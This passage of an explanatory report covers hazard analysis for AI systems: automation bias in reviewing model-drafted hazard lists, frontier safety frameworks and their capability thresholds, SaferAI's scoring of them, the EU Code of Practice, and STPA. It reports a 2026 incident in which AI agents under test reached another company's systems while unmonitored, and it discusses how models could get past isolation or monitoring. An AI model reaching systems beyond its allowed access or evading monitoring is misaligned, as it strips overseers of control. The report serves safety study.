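Siddique proposes a theory of how this could happen in safety work. The reviewer takes from the draft an idea of which kinds of hazard count, and so finds it harder to think of others. The reviewer then spends most of the available time checking entries, because that brings visible progress. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60% to 70% of reviewers' effort, but did not measure it. If the reviewer does think of a hazard that the model left out, the omission makes the idea seem doubtful. Managers who see a draft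 appear in minutes may also allow less time for the analysis.

In the theory, these effects multiply. In an invented example, an analyst working alone finds 60% of the hazards in the elevator system, and a model finds 40%. If they work separately and their omissions are unrelated, they miss 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% and find 76% together. Now suppose the analyst reads the model's draft first, and three of the effects each cut the analyst's ability to find hazards by 20%. Together they leave 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half, of that ability, so the analyst finds only about 30%. The pair then misses 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% and finds 58%, slightly less than the analyst would have found alone.

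Real losses could be much smaller, and an analyst and a model may share blind spots, which would reduce the benefit of working separately. But the order of work is easy to change. The analyst could list hazards first and then ask the model what is missing, as several workshop participants wanted to do.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews evidence for this safeguard from other kinds of decisions. People rely less on an AI's wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. Explanations are less dependable, because they can increase over-reliance. They reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. In hazard analysis, checking is often harder than that. For example, finding out whether a complaint reaches the scheduler may mean visiting the front desk.

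None of these studies tested the decide-first rule on engineers doing an STPA or FMEA. The rule also doesn't solve one of Siddique's problems, because an analyst may still delete a good finding when the model doesn't confirm it. The elevator company could require a written reason for every deletion. It would also have to give the analyst time to make the first list, and a manager may be reluctant to do that after watching a model produce a thousand hazards.

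## How do developers of the most capable models identify hazards?

An analyst of the elevator software can find out what it is for, where it runs and who reads its list. A company that trains a general-purpose model knows much less about how people will use it. One customer may use the model to tutor a child, another to write software and another to rank elevator repairs, and many of these uses begin only after release.

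### Why general-purpose models are harder to analyse

The methods described so far all start from a particular system. A harm matrix requires a list of stakeholders, FMEA requires a list of steps, and STPA requires a diagram of who controls what. A developer could list the uses first, as Herdel and colleagues did for facial recognition, but a chatbot that also writes code has many more uses than facial recognition does.

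It is also unclear what counts as part of the system. Suppose the property company connects a general-purpose model to its repair database. Help for the stranded employee may then depend on whether the front desk's complaints reach that database. The model's developer will probably never see this setup but still has to consider setups like it, because a model that can send out technicians poses different hazards from one that only answers questions.

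Developers also learn much of what a model can do only after training it. An engineer chooses the load that an elevator's brakes must hold, but nobody fully specifies a large model's abilities in advance. Tests reveal some of these abilities, and better instructions or additional software may reveal others later. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use.

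### Starting from a few catastrophes

Many developers deal with these problems by working backward from a few chosen catastrophic outcomes. They ask what a model would have to be able to do to cause them or help someone cause them, and test for those capabilities. A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy for doing this. It usually sets *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop.

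OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. High capabilities make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that has them. Critical capabilities could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, so OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

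A capability has to meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it in this way. The last column below gives examples of harms that each criterion would probably exclude.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What it might exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm | A harm whose mechanism nobody has worked out |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | A gradual loss of skills among people who rely on the model |
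| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | An employee stranded for two weeks |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Fraud that criminals could already commit as cheaply |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Immediate harm, or harm that nobody can feasibly remedy | Slow damage that a company could still reverse |

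This is a selection by severity, much like choosing two sticky stories from a large set. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would receive attention in proportion to their size. Outsiders can dispute OpenAI's criteria because it publishes them, whereas a developer who reads two sticky stories cannot tell what the generator discarded. But the criteria cover more than severity, so a harm could be severe enough to qualify and still be left off the list because nobody has invented a test for it.

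OpenAI reduces this problem by keeping a second list for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. This list includes working for long periods without human direction, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological threats. The company studies these capabilities and may later move them to the main list.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company has continued to rate models under the existing framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In November, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported the same rating for another model.

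The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a broader scope, with four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The financial threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* is at least 200 times higher, although OpenAI calls that older document the foundation of its approach. OpenAI has no capability tiers yet for harmful manipulation, and it considers monitoring after release a better way to address much of it than testing before release.

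### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment.

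Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk identification, OpenAI scored highest at 32%, and the median was 16%. A company that copied the best passage for each criterion from any of the frameworks would still score only 47% on risk identification.

| Part of risk identification | Result |
|---|---|
| Covering known risks | OpenAI highest at 63%, then Google DeepMind at 43% |
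| Explaining why some risks are left out | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 above 10% |
| Finding unknown kinds of risk | Nine companies at 0%, the other three no higher than 10% |
| Modelling how risks lead to harm | Meta 41%, xAI 31%, the rest between 4% and 29% |
| Giving priority to severe and probable risks | From 0% to 75%, with Cohere highest |

Meta led on risk modelling because it maps possible causal paths to each catastrophic outcome and publishes scenarios with the capabilities that would enable them. The mapping resembles a fault tree. xAI sets out five steps in a weapons scenario, which the researchers considered the best published example. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, much as FMEA multiplies its three scores, but doesn't seem to connect the result to scenarios.

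Cohere had the clearest process for assessing likelihood and severity, but its 7% for risk identification tied for the lowest score, which shows that setting priorities is not enough. It excludes radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI, saying that the research on them is still immature. Weak evidence is a poor reason to stop looking for such risks, though it may be a good reason not to assign them precise probabilities.

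The near-zero scores for unknown risks are the most important result here. Most companies monitor two to four familiar categories, and none describes a process for discovering new ones. OpenAI once had such a process. An early version of its *Preparedness Framework* included a workstream for adding new categories and called the existing list "almost certainly not exhaustive".

Stelling and colleagues scored only documents, so their scores may not reflect what companies do. A company may search thoroughly for hazards in private, or break a promise it has made. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The criteria also reward a company for describing a process, even a badly designed one.

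There are also reasons to be cautious about the benchmark. Its main source is a risk management framework by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the scoring study, and SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers call the benchmark aspirational and accept that others might score some passages differently. Anthropic's score is for a policy it replaced in February 2026. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI therefore means very little, but these problems are unlikely to account for nine zeros on the same criterion.

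### What the European code requires

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires developers of the most advanced models to analyse at least four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out the search in more detail:

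1. Compile a list of risks that could stem from the model, starting from types given in an appendix. Take into account outside research, information about similar models, and past incidents and near misses.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
3. Decide which of them are *systemic risks* of the model, and add the four specified ones whatever the result.
4. Write scenarios for each systemic risk.

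The code's requirement to write scenarios is one sentence long. Companies must develop "appropriate" scenarios, and the number and level of detail must also be appropriate. The code doesn't prescribe a method such as STPA or a fault tree, so a company could write two pages or two hundred and argue that either was appropriate.

Under later measures, a company must build its risk models on the scenarios, using methods that are at least state of the art, and then estimate the probability and severity of harm. It may present the estimate as a risk matrix, the format that Cox showed can rank risks in the wrong order. Model testing must include open-ended tests intended to find unexpected behaviour. Such testing is close to what Stelling and colleagues found missing from the companies' own frameworks.

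The code also uses capability thresholds, called risk tiers. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do now. A company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. The code combines a short list of catastrophes with a wider search, but the company judges how wide that search should be.

*Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's public summary of how it meets these duties, refers to "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks and developing scenarios, but its section on identification names none of them. Companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted version of their framework, so the regulator may know much more than the public.

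Signing the code is voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind the code. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission starting on 2 August 2026. The Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. The experts who led the drafting of the code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties on systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the code could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopt it.

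### The case for STPA

A company could meet the requirement for a structured process by using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that safety engineers already use. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) points out that companies' frameworks describe workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of finding hazards. He argues that STPA would suit these companies because a model works among filters, monitors, reviewers and emergency procedures, and the combination could fail even if each part does its job.

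Mylius tested STPA on a published scenario about a model used inside an AI company and concluded that it can identify causes that unstructured work may miss. STPA also makes it easier to trace each safeguard to the loss it is supposed to prevent. Capability thresholds are less useful for this tracing. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had justified in advance why its thresholds and safeguards would together keep risk at an acceptable level.

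In this small demonstration, Mylius lists 18 hazards but analyzes only one further. The six losses in his table, such as lost productivity and a damaged reputation, all fall on the company, though he notes that a full analysis could include other stakeholders. To show that people would have missed the causes he found without STPA, someone would have to give the same scenario to a comparable team that doesn't use it.

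Mylius also cites a pilot study at Google to show that the method can work without much labor. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service, and fixing those defects in advance "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If part-time meant half-time, the study took about five months of one person's work. That is a good result for that much work, but the pilot concerned the reliability of an online service, whose engineers know what it is supposed to do.

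He proposes using STPA alongside capability thresholds and model tests. It could also improve a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. A safety case can address only the hazards its writers have thought of, so even a well-argued one may omit an important hazard. This has become a practical concern because OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) includes safety cases among the company's new procedures.

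### Lessons from the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later concluded that it should not rely on isolated test environments alone to contain highly capable models.

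This is the company's own account, but it suggests that the hazard was partly known. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* already warned that a model able to get past isolation or monitoring could weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. The company had identified the general hazard but misjudged how soon it would matter. A longer list of harms might not have corrected that mistake.

An analysis of the company's own decisions might have done more. In STPA, not switching on monitoring is a missing control action, and the analyst next asks what the person responsible believed about the model and why. If the decision depends on an estimate of the model's abilities, and the only evidence is a test that gives a lower bound, the analyst has found a weak point without predicting any particular incident. This is easier to see in hindsight.

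The incident also shows that a hazard analysis should include the developer's own tests within the system boundary. OpenAI's 2025 framework required protection against a misaligned model with High cyber capabilities before large-scale internal use, but this model was still being tested. The company now treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

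### A short list or a wider search?

Companies have good reason to concentrate on a few catastrophes. Aviation became safer partly because people studied accidents, but a company cannot count on learning from an engineered pandemic. A short list also lets a company prepare demanding tests and decide in advance what results would make it stop. A search as broad as the one for the hiking app could find so many hazards in a general-purpose model that the company overlooks the few that threaten thousands of lives.

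Defenders of a short list can also argue that somebody else is better placed to find the smaller harms. The property company knows its buildings, so it should be the one to discover that an employee depends on a single elevator, which the model's developer could hardly find out.

This division of labour fails when a harm is small in each place but common overall. Suppose 10,000 property companies use the same model to rank repairs, and it consistently ranks elevators that few people ride too low. Each company may see one stranded employee and blame bad luck, while the developer sees no single incident with 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Recognising the pattern requires looking across customers, which few besides the developer can do. Under the European code's wider search, the developer could identify the pattern as a risk to fundamental rights, but only if it thought to look.

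The choice of catastrophes is also open to dispute. Experts in the Delphi study rated concentration of power about as severe as weapons and cyberattacks, but neither of OpenAI's frameworks includes it as a category. It would not easily meet the criteria for tracking, because it may happen gradually and no test of a model closely measures it.

The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of breadth. A company can keep its list of outcomes short and still search widely for their causes, including its own mistakes in testing and supervision. The outcomes it already tracks would serve as the losses in an STPA. The July incident supports at least this wider search for causes, because the weakness lay in how the company supervised a capability it was already tracking. The extra work of searching also looks modest compared with the resources developers already put into safeguards. OpenAI's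 new monitoring, for example, adds about 20% to the computing it needs, by Constantin's account.

A broad search for new harmful outcomes is harder to justify in full, since nobody knows when to stop. A small permanent team would cost less and could still correct the list. The workstream in OpenAI's early framework is one model. The team could draw on open-ended tests, incident records and customer complaints, and report which harms it had decided not to track and why.
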